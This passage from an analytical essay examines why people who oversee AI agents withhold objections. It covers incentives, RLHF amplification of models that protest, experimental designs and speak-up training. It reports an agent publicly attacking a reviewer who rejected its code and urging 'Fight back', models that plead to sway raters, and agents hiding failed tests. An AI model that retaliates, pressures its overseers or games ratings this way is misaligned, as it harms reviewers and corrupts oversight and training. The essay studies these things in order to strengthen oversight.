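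This arrangement could fail if the employer loses nothing when bad code is approved. Suppose customers, rather than the shop, have to spend the 50 hours getting their money back. The shop would still lose an average of two hours for each rejection, so it would save time if its reviewers approved everything. The shop needs to be responsible for the double charges as well as the reprisals.

An employer also can't stop strangers from believing an accusation against a reviewer, though it can pay her for the time she spends answering it. Volunteers like Shambaugh may have nobody to pay them for that time.

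These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of retaliation, which may now be well below 2%. MJ Rathbun submitted code to many projects, but Shambaugh knew of no other attacks by it. People also don't decide only by adding up hours. Many reviewers would reject the change because it is wrong, and others would dread a public attack much more than 100 hours of ordinary work.

### Why giving way invites more threats

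The chance of a reprisal can also depend on how earlier reviewers responded to one. If they accepted code after an attack, agents and their operators have more reason to attack again.

In a second post, MJ Rathbun listed what it had learned from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". If Shambaugh had reopened the request, an agent that consulted such notes before its next task would have had an example of an attack that worked, and other agents could have found the same example online. Shambaugh says he wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that might read it.

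Agents also make attacks so easy that they can be worthwhile even if they rarely succeed. Suppose an accepted change is worth 20 hours of work to an operator. If a person needs ten hours to research and write an attack, it has to succeed at least half the time to be worthwhile. If an agent can do it for the equivalent of six minutes of work, it only has to succeed once in 200 attempts. A few frightened reviewers could therefore make it worthwhile to attack all the others.

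Someone who reviews the same agent's work repeatedly may benefit from standing firm. Suppose the reviewer at the online shop expects ten faulty changes. She would lose ten hours by approving them all, and an average of 20 hours by rejecting them all if the chance of a reprisal stayed at 2%. But suppose the operator realises after two rejections that she won't give in, and the chance falls to 0.5%. She would then lose an average of four hours from the first two rejections and four from the other eight, which is less in total than the ten hours she would lose by approving all the changes.

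When a reviewer deals with an agent only once, this benefit goes to whoever reviews the agent's work next. An employer that handles thousands of changes gets the benefit itself, so it has another reason to endure reprisals.

Refusing to give in won't stop every attack. The agent MJ Rathbun may have attacked Shambaugh because its personality file encouraged it to be combative, without considering what it would gain. An agent like that might attack however often reviewers refused. To prevent this, its operator would have to change its instructions or stop it from publishing without permission.

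Reviewers also shouldn't reject good work just to prove that threats don't affect them. An agent may be right about the code even if it is abusive about the person who rejected it. A company may also have good reasons to offer all AI systems some concessions openly and in advance. After an attack, the company could ask a second reviewer, whom the agent hasn't named, to judge the code without seeing the accusations. If that reviewer accepts the code, the company can reverse its decision and say publicly that the code was the reason.

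## How much do withheld objections damage oversight and training?

An overseer who keeps quiet about a fault does harm only if she had noticed it and somebody would have acted on her report. The damage depends on how well the rest of oversight works, whether a second reviewer would have spoken up, and whether developers use her judgements to train a model. Nobody seems to have measured this for professional overseers of AI, so calculations have to use invented numbers. They can show what makes the damage larger or smaller, but not how large it is.

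### Multiplying the three stages

Suppose an agent's work at the online shop contains 50 serious faults in a year. Reviewers notice 80% of them and report 90% of those they notice, and someone acts on 90% of the reports. The shop then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 64.8%, of the faults, and about 18 of the 50 get through.

If the reviewers begin to hold back and report only 60% of the faults they notice, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43.2%, and about 28 faults get through. A 60% reporting rate is possible, since only 64% of the students in Violato and colleagues' simulation challenged the senior doctor, but it is probably closer to a bad case than a typical one for code review.

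The shop would also stop 43.2% of the faults if its reviewers noticed only 53% of them, perhaps because of automation bias, but still reported 90% of what they noticed. Someone who counts only the faults that reach customers can't tell timid reviewers from inattentive ones.

Silence does more damage when the other stages work well. The same fall in reporting that lets 11 more faults through when reviewers notice 80% of them would let only about three more through if they noticed 20%. So if inattention is as common as some people think, the shop would gain little from bolder reviewers until they noticed more faults. Better tools for finding faults would increase the damage done by silence.

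Multiplying the rates for each stage also assumes that the stages don't affect each other, but they do if reviewers soften their reports. Suppose reviewers report 90% of the faults they notice but word half of the reports so mildly that managers act on only 50% of the mild ones. Managers then act on 70% of reports overall, and about 25 faults get through. The shop's records would show reviewers reporting faults as often as before, so the managers would seem to be at fault.

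### When both reviewers keep quiet

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers keep quiet about the same faults. Suppose two people check every change, both notice the same 80% of faults, and each keeps quiet about 40% of those. If their silences are independent, both keep quiet about 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the faults they notice. The shop then stops about 60% of all faults, nearly as many as it did with one reviewer who reported every fault they noticed. But if they always keep quiet about the same faults, both are silent about 40% of the faults they notice, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

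Most pairs of reviewers will be somewhere in between. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants face a similar problem, because someone who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make the next. Since 1983 they have used a method called THERP, which has five levels of dependence between two failures. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its equations into one. If the second failure would have a probability of *k* by itself, its probability after a first failure is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Applied to the two reviewers, with *k* at 0.4, the formula gives:

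| Dependence (*a*) | Both silent about a fault they noticed | Faults that get through, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (0%) | 16% | 20 |
| Low (5%) | 17.2% | 20 |
| Moderate (14.3%) | 19.4% | 21 |
| High (50%) | 28% | 24 |
| Complete (100%) | 40% | 28 |

Engineers have used the percentages in the first column for more than four decades, but the percentages have no documented technical basis. Yang and Park tried to estimate better ones using data from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two sessions in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about two reviewers, but they suggest that engineers' usual figures for dependence could be too low in some settings.

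How often two reviewers withhold the same objections should depend on why they stay silent. If one keeps quiet because she is unsure of herself with payment code, a more confident colleague may still object. But if both expect the same manager to be annoyed, or the same agent to send ten pages in reply, they will tend to stay silent about the same changes.

Two reviewers can withhold the same objections even if they never talk to each other. Suppose they notice the same faults. Half are ordinary bugs that both always report, and half involve the agent hiding something. If each reviewer independently keeps quiet about 80% of the second kind, each is silent about 40% of all faults. Both are silent about 64% of the second kind, or 32% of all faults. That is twice the 16% expected if each reviewer's silence were spread evenly across both kinds. The faults that neither reports are also all of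 the more worrying kind.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that journals and conferences, which already use several reviewers, can't fix unreliable reviews just by adding more. They describe reviewers who avoid committing themselves, sometimes because they fear retaliation. Editors find it hard to tell this from honest disagreement because there is no agreed measure of a paper's novelty or importance. Their argument is about human reviewers of human work, and many software faults are easier to check. For example, a tester can drop the connection during a test payment and see whether the customer is charged twice. But deciding whether a model is safe to release is more like judging a paper's importance, so two evasive reviewers could easily be mistaken for undecided ones.

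### How lenient ratings change a model

An overseer's silence about one change affects whoever uses that change, but a lenient rating used to train a model can affect everyone who later uses the model.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a user who has found a bug. In the first, the model just fixes the bug. In the second, it fixes the bug less well, says the criticism was hurtful, and asks not to be marked down. The raters think the second reply is worse, but they rate it leniently because they feel sorry for the model.

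Developers often train a reward model on such choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score. If one reply scores *d* points more than another, raters prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If the protesting reply is worse by 0.5, honest raters prefer it 38% of the time. If leniency adds 0.8 to its score, it leads by 0.3, and lenient raters prefer it 57% of the time. A reward model trained on the lenient raters' choices will score the protesting reply higher, because those choices don't record the raters' reasons.

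The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. They usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, partly to stop the chatbot from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the chatbot's probabilities have changed, multiplied by a weight. The developers choose the weight, and a smaller one allows a bigger change.

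*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if this training works perfectly. Each reply's new probability is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ penalty weight). If there are only two kinds of reply, training therefore multiplies the odds of a protest by e^(difference in score ÷ penalty weight).

Suppose the original model protests 5% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526, and the penalty weight is 0.5. The steps are:

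| | Honest ratings | Lenient ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the protesting reply, relative to the other | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Chance that raters prefer it | 38% | 57% |
| Training multiplies the odds of a protest by | e^(−1) = 0.37 | e^(0.6) = 1.82 |
| New odds | 0.0194 | 0.0959 |
| Share of replies that protest after training | 1.9% | 8.8% |

When raters score protests leniently rather than honestly, training makes protests more common instead of rarer. Later raters would then see more protests and have more chances to be lenient, so the effect could build up over several rounds of training.

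The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a penalty weight of 0.1, lenient ratings would raise protests to 51%. But lenient ratings can amplify a habit the model already has much more easily than they can create one. If the original model protested only once in 10,000 replies, then with a weight of 0.5 the trained model would protest about twice in 10,000.

The effect also depends on how many raters are lenient. If a quarter are, raters as a whole prefer the protesting reply 43% of the time, and training cuts protests from 5% to 2.8%, rather than to 1.9%. In this example, training would make protests more common only if more than about 62% of raters were lenient.

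Leniency applied equally to every reply does no harm. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Adding 0.8 to every score leaves those differences unchanged. Leniency distorts training when raters give it to some replies and not others, as they would if protests swayed them.

A few heavy losses can also outweigh many narrow wins, because under the Bradley-Terry model the average reward gap between protesting and ordinary replies depends on the log-odds of each comparison. Suppose a protesting reply wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where its protest is outrageous. The nine narrow wins add about 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, and the loss subtracts 2.9, so the reward model still scores protests lower on average. Raters who are lenient about mild complaints but firm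 about bad ones may therefore do little damage.

Developers who discovered the leniency could correct for it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing a model's agreement with users' mistakes. In this example, their method would subtract 0.3 from the score of every protesting reply and keep protests at 5%. Subtracting 0.8 would cancel the leniency entirely. Either correction needs a reliable way to detect protests, and a hint of disappointment is harder to detect than begging. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can also redirect training pressure towards another. The paper covers biases such as a preference for long answers, but a model penalised for begging might similarly learn to sound wounded.

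### Looking for leniency in real ratings

There appear to be no published data on whether people rate an AI system's work more highly because it protests. The closest evidence, from ordinary users and from people who rate other people, is mixed.

Shapira and colleagues provide good evidence that biased scores change a model's behaviour. They collected questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models scored agreement higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. They suggest that raters may prefer replies that spare the user's feelings, but raters who are kind to users will not necessarily be kind to a model.

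Users judge refusals, one kind of unwelcome reply, harshly. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. Kireyev also used chat records to compare cases where a model happened to refuse a request with cases where it answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

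These users do not seem reluctant to disappoint a chatbot. But a refusal leaves the user without an answer, while an agent can complain and still do the work. How a model explains itself may also matter. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. This isn't clear evidence of pity, because an explanation contains information that a plea does not.

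Tone generally seems to have a small effect on ratings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the answers people chose were slightly more joyful and loving than those they rejected, which were slightly angrier. Sentiment and politeness had limited influence by themselves. This suggests that an aggrieved tone would do little to raise a reply's rating. But even a small bias could matter, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard training can magnify subtle quirks in rating data.

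In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), 38 participants said a chatbot's display of emotion made them sympathetic and willing to support it, while others saw no need to comfort a program. Sympathy could lead to lenient ratings, but these participants were explaining why they would comfort a chatbot, not rating its work.

Users' warmth has already affected training in another way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model partly on the heart emojis people gave its chatbot's messages. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them. It also became more bubbly, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often gave a heart when ending a conversation warmly, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The hearts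 also led the reward model to mark down some correct refusals.

Courtesy could have a similar effect. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model built from ordinary conversations, using a classifier that counts a user's gratitude as a sign of clear satisfaction. If some users say thank you out of habit after a mediocre answer, the classifier may record satisfaction they didn't feel.

A GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic shows that such signals can do damage in a real product. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Those users probably liked being agreed with, so this case too shows that ratings can mislead training, but not that anyone held back criticism to spare the model.

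The best measurements of leniency come from studies of people rating other people. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers. The share of jobs rated a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% over about six to nine years. For a time, the site also asked employers for a private rating, hidden from freelancers and other employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave that freelancer at least four stars.

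Employers may have feared an angry response, or they may not have wanted to hurt someone's prospects. A change to the site after ten months helped to separate these motives. The site began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given which score. Fear of retaliation should therefore have had little effect, but the ratings began rising immediately. The wording of employers' written reviews changed little, which suggests that the work had not suddenly improved. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers were reluctant to harm the freelancers.

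A rater may have less reason to worry about a model's prospects, because a model doesn't need to earn a living. The same paper suggests that ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out because they are less personal. Raters might treat an AI system more like a product than a freelancer, unless it pleads with them or a colleague of theirs built it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

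Private ratings could help with oversight too. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did not record what testers had noticed. A better one would plant faults in some of an agent's changes and ask professional reviewers to check them in four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the change and privately estimates the chance that it contains a serious fault.
2. She reads the agent's explanation and makes a second private estimate.
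3. She writes her official report, which decides whether the change goes ahead.
4. The researchers show her the relevant lines and pay her to look for a fault again.

Researchers would tell a random half of the reviewers that the agent will see their reports and can reply, and tell the other half that it won't see them. Only the researchers would see the private estimates.

The reviewers need a reason to answer the private questions honestly. Researchers could pay £1 for each estimate, minus the square of its error. A reviewer who thinks there is a 70% chance of a fault would earn 79p on average by reporting 70% and 70p by reporting 40%. Paying a bonus for every suspected fault would encourage her to report suspicions she doesn't have. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers often don't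 explain why they set pay as they did, though it can affect the results. Of the 88 studies that described the parts of their payments, 47 combined basic pay with a bonus.

Suppose reviewers whose reports are visible to the agent object to 48 out of 100 faulty changes. The private estimates could reveal why they missed the other 52. In this invented example, a reviewer "suspects a fault" if she thinks one is more likely than not:

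| Main cause | Suspect a fault before the explanation | Still suspect it afterwards | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| Belief in the agent's explanation | 80 | 53 | 48 |
| Failure to notice | 53 | 53 | 48 |

The fourth step helps explain why a reviewer missed a fault. A reviewer who finds it quickly once someone points to the right lines probably hadn't looked closely enough, while one who still can't see it may lack the skill.

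Comparing the two groups shows whether reviewers withhold objections because of the agent. If each group suspects 80 faults, and reviewers report 48 (60%) when the agent can see their reports but 72 (90%) when it cannot, the agent's ability to see and answer the reports would explain the difference. If both groups report 48, the reviewers are probably holding back for another reason, such as the work of writing a report or concern about what their manager will think.

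Earlier research gives some reason to expect that when people don't object to an AI system, it is more often because they believe it than because they are keeping quiet about a disagreement. Machines tend to exert little social pressure, but *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that when a task is very uncertain, people can become more inclined to follow robots because they assume the robots are right. However, those robots were not colleagues that people depended on every day.

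The human audience has to be the same in both groups. Almog's freelancers relied less on AI advice when an HR specialist could see them doing so, and *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a similar effect when the observer was a researcher with no influence on people's pay. If managers saw reports only when the agent did, researchers could mistake concern about the manager for concern about the agent.

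The private questions could change what reviewers do. A reviewer who has just put the chance of a fault at 70% may look harder at the next change or feel obliged to report this one. Researchers should therefore have a third group write only official reports. They should also keep planted faults fairly rare, because reviewers who find them in half the changes will be more alert than they are at work.

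If faults are rare, reviewers would have to check a lot of work to find enough of them for the experiment. Researchers would need about 30 suspected faults in each group to reliably detect a fall in reporting from 90% to 60%, but almost 700 to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. The real numbers would be higher, because several reports from the same reviewer provide less information than the same number from different people. A small experiment could rule out widespread silence but would probably miss a mild tendency to hold back.

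A similar design would work for ratings. Researchers could add a plea to half of a model's replies, changing nothing else, and vary what happens to the scores. If the plea raises scores only when the model can see and respond to them, raters are probably trying to avoid a reaction. If it also raises scores that the model can't see but developers will use in training, raters may be unwilling to harm the model, as employers were with freelancers. If it raises even private scores that nobody will use, the plea has changed what raters think of the work, so asking them to be more candid would not help.

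## What gets people to voice objections?

Airlines and hospitals have spent decades trying to get junior staff to challenge senior ones. Their methods could help overseers of AI who keep quiet out of fear or tact, but not those who never notice a fault. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from human teams, and much of it from simulations.

### Crew training

The best-known method is crew resource management (CRM), which covers communication, leadership, teamwork and decision-making. The law now requires flight and cabin crews to train in it. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) traces CRM to a workshop that NASA held in 1979, after a series of accidents that people blamed partly on authoritarian captains. One of CRM's early aims was to make it easier for a first officer to correct a captain.

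Trainees generally like CRM, but its effect on safety is unclear. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine and other dangerous industries. Results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer. Any effect on airline safety would be hard to detect because serious accidents are rare and researchers have hardly any untrained crews for comparison.

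Hospital studies show a clearer effect on behaviour. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies from acute care. Training improved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and behaviour by 1.25. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person had better attitudes than about 59% of untrained people and behaved better than about 89% of them. The behaviour measured was teamwork in general, not just challenging a superior, and there was too little evidence to say whether the effects lasted or helped patients.

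Aircrew still often keep quiet. In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), 1,751 crew members reported that they had stayed silent in half of the situations where they might have spoken up. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. The main reasons for silence were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. Without similar figures from before crew resource management (CRM), we can't tell whether crews used to speak up even less. Perkins, who analysed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a US airline, argues that pilots would silence themselves less if airlines taught neglected skills such as recognising bias.

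Pollitt and colleagues also describe complaints that CRM has become a "checkbox" exercise, which some companies deliver through lectures or online modules that trainees complete alone. A yearly slideshow about candour would probably do little to get an AI company's reviewers to voice objections.

### Scripts for challenging a superior

Some courses teach people what to say when they object. One script, called PACE, has four levels: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The reviewer at the online shop could start by asking, "What happens if the connection drops?" If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she could write, "I think this may charge people twice," and then, "I won't approve this until someone shows me that it can't." At the last level, she could block the release and phone whoever is responsible for payments.

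Under the simpler two-challenge rule, someone who gets no adequate answer to a concern raises it again, and if that fails, takes over or goes to someone with more authority. The rule could help a person reviewing a coding agent's work even if she isn't afraid of the agent, because it limits how long she has to argue. After two unconvincing replies, however long they are, she takes the matter to another person.

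A clear question can help even if the person asking it has guessed wrong. A doctor's account on KevinMD (2013) describes an operation in which the patient's blood pressure had fallen. The doctor asked the surgeon whether the patient might still be bleeding. The patient wasn't bleeding, but when the surgeons looked, they found a retractor blocking the flow of blood back to his heart. A vague remark about blood pressure might not have made them look.

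Trials of training people to challenge their supervisors have had mixed results. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) reports that anaesthesia residents who had this training did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had only general teamwork training.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) found no such benefit among more experienced doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthesiologists to take a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each did something the participants had reason to question. Those who had already taken the workshop were not significantly more likely to speak up to any of the three.

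Uncertainty about the issue and respect for the other person's experience were among the obstacles participants mentioned most often. A script can help someone phrase a doubt, but not judge whether it is justified. Participants said a second opinion was one thing that helped. A quick way to simulate a dropped connection might help the reviewer more than a lesson in assertiveness.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) compares this trial with an earlier one by Pian-Smith and colleagues, in which a similar workshop did improve behaviour. But Pian-Smith's team had told participants that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and people in a real operation aren't told this. In both trials, participants were less likely to speak up to the nurse. This casts doubt on the idea that overseers will correct an agent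 freely because it ranks below them. People may also fail to challenge someone because they pay little attention to what that person does.

### Saying and doing

Training can improve people's attitudes towards speaking up without changing their behaviour. In one study that O'Donovan and McAuliffe review, interns took a course in which they watched videos of senior doctors describing times they had struggled to be assertive. These interns had better attitudes towards speaking up to seniors than interns who had not yet taken the course, but they did not behave significantly differently in exercises with actors playing patients. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, an earlier review, describes two studies in which behaviour improved and three in which more people said they felt able to speak up.

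Training can get people to speak up more without making them more confident that they will. In *U Can't Touch This*, Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022) had two-person anaesthesia teams work with a doctor who deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. At first nobody objected, although participants' confidence that they would speak up was high, averaging 5.5 out of 7. Twelve teams then had a lesson on hygiene. Another eight had the same lesson, discussed why they kept quiet, and learned a simple script. When the doctor broke the rules again, these eight teams spoke up 13% more than the others, but participants' confidence had not changed.

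The size of this improvement is uncertain because there were only 20 teams. But the confidence scores suggest that a company can't take reviewers' word that they feel free to object as proof that they do.

Reducing differences in rank may not be enough either. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes a simulation in which a supervisor told anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most trainees obeyed, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy.

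Taylor and colleagues found that obstetricians often missed hints from their co-workers. They think script training has been "largely unsuccessful" partly because it puts the burden on junior staff and ignores the leader's responsibility, and they suggest teaching leaders to recognise hints. A manager who reads "might be worth another look at the retries" could learn to reply, "Are you saying it's unsafe?" Review software could also hold a release until someone has answered every question a reviewer has raised. Trivial questions would delay some releases, but timid reviewers would get answers without having to be more assertive.

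### Confidential reports

People who fear a reaction may prefer to report a problem to someone who can't punish them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which lets pilots report mistakes to an organisation with no power over their licences. NASA staff remove names from the reports before adding them to a public database. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

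The number of reports is a poor measure of whether a system for raising concerns works. In one hospital programme that O'Donovan and McAuliffe review, staff learned how to respond to unprofessional behaviour, and reports of it rose over the next three years. This could mean that staff became more willing to report or that behaviour got worse. After another course, the number of near misses and serious incidents that needed a formal investigation fell sharply, which could mean that care became safer or that staff reported less.

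A confidential report would suit the reviewer if she found that the agent hides failed tests and didn't want to embarrass the colleague who set it up. It would be less useful for the retries, because the team wants to release the change today and an investigator might not read the report until next week. In a team of four, her colleagues could guess who wrote it. Investigators would also have to spend time on mistaken or malicious reports.

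### If the reviewer is afraid

No single remedy will suit every workplace, or even everyone in one workplace. In Niederhauser and Schwappach's survey of Swiss clinics, nurses and therapists were more likely than physicians to see ineffectiveness as a barrier to speaking up, while therapists more often said the risk was unclear. Nurses may therefore need evidence that somebody acts on their reports, and therapists may need help judging the risk.

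A reviewer who fears that an AI agent will retaliate could send her objection through a channel the agent can't read, much as some employees have moved sensitive conversations out of an agent's reach. The company has to make sure the channel is separate, because an agent with access to the team's files and messages may also be able to read documents the team thinks are private. Even with a separate channel, the agent might guess who rejected its work, so the company should still bear any losses from a reprisal.

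The main drawback is losing the agent's reply. If the bank really does ignore duplicate charges, the agent could have resolved the objection in a sentence. To avoid such false alarms, a colleague could send the agent the technical question without the reviewer's name or verdict.

A separate channel for objections won't help an overseer who is afraid of her manager if he reads them. Someone outside the team would need to receive her objections and perhaps set her pay, because auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

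If an overseer is reluctant to disagree with a whole group, a second AI could argue the minority case first. People sometimes ask a colleague to act as devil's advocate, but the group may not take an assigned argument seriously, and may resent the person who makes it. Resentment matters less for an AI because it has no standing in the group to lose.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, who discussed by text whom to promote or which company to work with. The instructions gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder choice, and everyone believed the seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus. In one of each group's two discussions, an AI argued against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

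On a seven-point scale, juniors' average satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 without the AI to 4.96 with it. Their sense that it was safe to speak rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this change was not statistically significant, and an experiment with only 12 juniors could easily miss a real effect. These ratings of how juniors felt don't show that they objected more often or that the groups made better decisions.

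An AI that objects every eight messages will also object when nothing is wrong. People may learn to ignore it, or assume it has already raised anything important. At the online shop, a second AI could be more useful if it had to describe a specific way customers might pay twice. But if it ran on the same model as the coding agent, it might miss the same problems.

### If she is being tactful

When a reviewer goes easy on an agent because it seems upset, a third party could collect her rating and pass on only the facts. The third party could also remove pleas and complaints from the agent's explanation before she reads it. These steps may achieve little with an ordinary chatbot, since Heyselaar's participants rated a computer no more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating. They make more sense for a system that begs, although removing the begging could also remove useful information,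 such as a sign that the system is malfunctioning.

Privacy may not be enough if she is reluctant to harm the model, as employers in the online marketplace were reluctant to harm freelancers. It could help to ask her only whether the code works and leave decisions about the model's future to others.

Another approach is to have the review form require the most serious problem with each change, so that a reviewer isn't being unkind by naming one. The danger is that objections become a formality. If one change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who must object to all of them will write 199 objections about minor or imaginary problems. The rule would also bring back the minor comments that reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey had dropped to save attention for serious faults.

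A better form might include questions about the worst thing the change could plausibly do and how likely that is. She could then report a small risk without pretending to be sure of it. Small risks are often worth reporting. If an uncaught fault takes up 50 hours of other people's time and checking an objection takes two, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. At 4%, 24 out of 25 objections would be false alarms. Checking would still save the company as much time as it used, but only if managers kept doing it after a long run of false alarms.

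Rotating reviewers could help if a reviewer has become attached to the agent or friendly with the colleague who runs it. However, the anaesthesiologists in Raemer and colleagues' study cited familiarity with the other person as both a barrier to speaking up and a help. New reviewers also have to learn how the payment software works and which mistakes the agent tends to make. If an agent retaliates, someone who reviews its work only once has less to gain by standing firm.

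### If she trusts the agent too much

Scripts and private channels won't help a reviewer who believes the agent's explanation. She could instead record her own judgement before the agent explains itself, which should reduce anchoring. The record could also help a reviewer who gives way under pressure. If she puts the chance that a change will charge customers twice at 70% and approves it an hour later, someone can ask what changed her mind.

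That record can do harm if the people who evaluate reviewers see it. Almog's freelancers, for example, became less accurate when an HR specialist could see how often they switched to an AI's answer. A reviewer might similarly stick to a mistaken first judgement to avoid looking indecisive. The company could keep first judgements out of performance reviews and treat a well-explained change of mind as good work.

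Teams discussing a release can do the same by leaving the agent out of the conversation until everyone has written down a view. This takes longer, and people will sometimes worry about a problem the agent could have ruled out at once.

### If she is tired

Most of these measures give the reviewer more to do. Suppose she reviews 40 changes a day, and recording a judgement in advance adds three minutes to each. She would lose two hours a day and probably review the last few changes less carefully. Recording judgements only for the four changes that affect payments would take 12 minutes.

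Overseers seem to prefer checking selectively. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, or focusing on borderline grades. They also wanted to discuss the work with other overseers. These are reports of how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

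Selective checking will miss faults in changes that look harmless. A company can estimate how many by fully reviewing a random sample of those changes, ideally early in the day.
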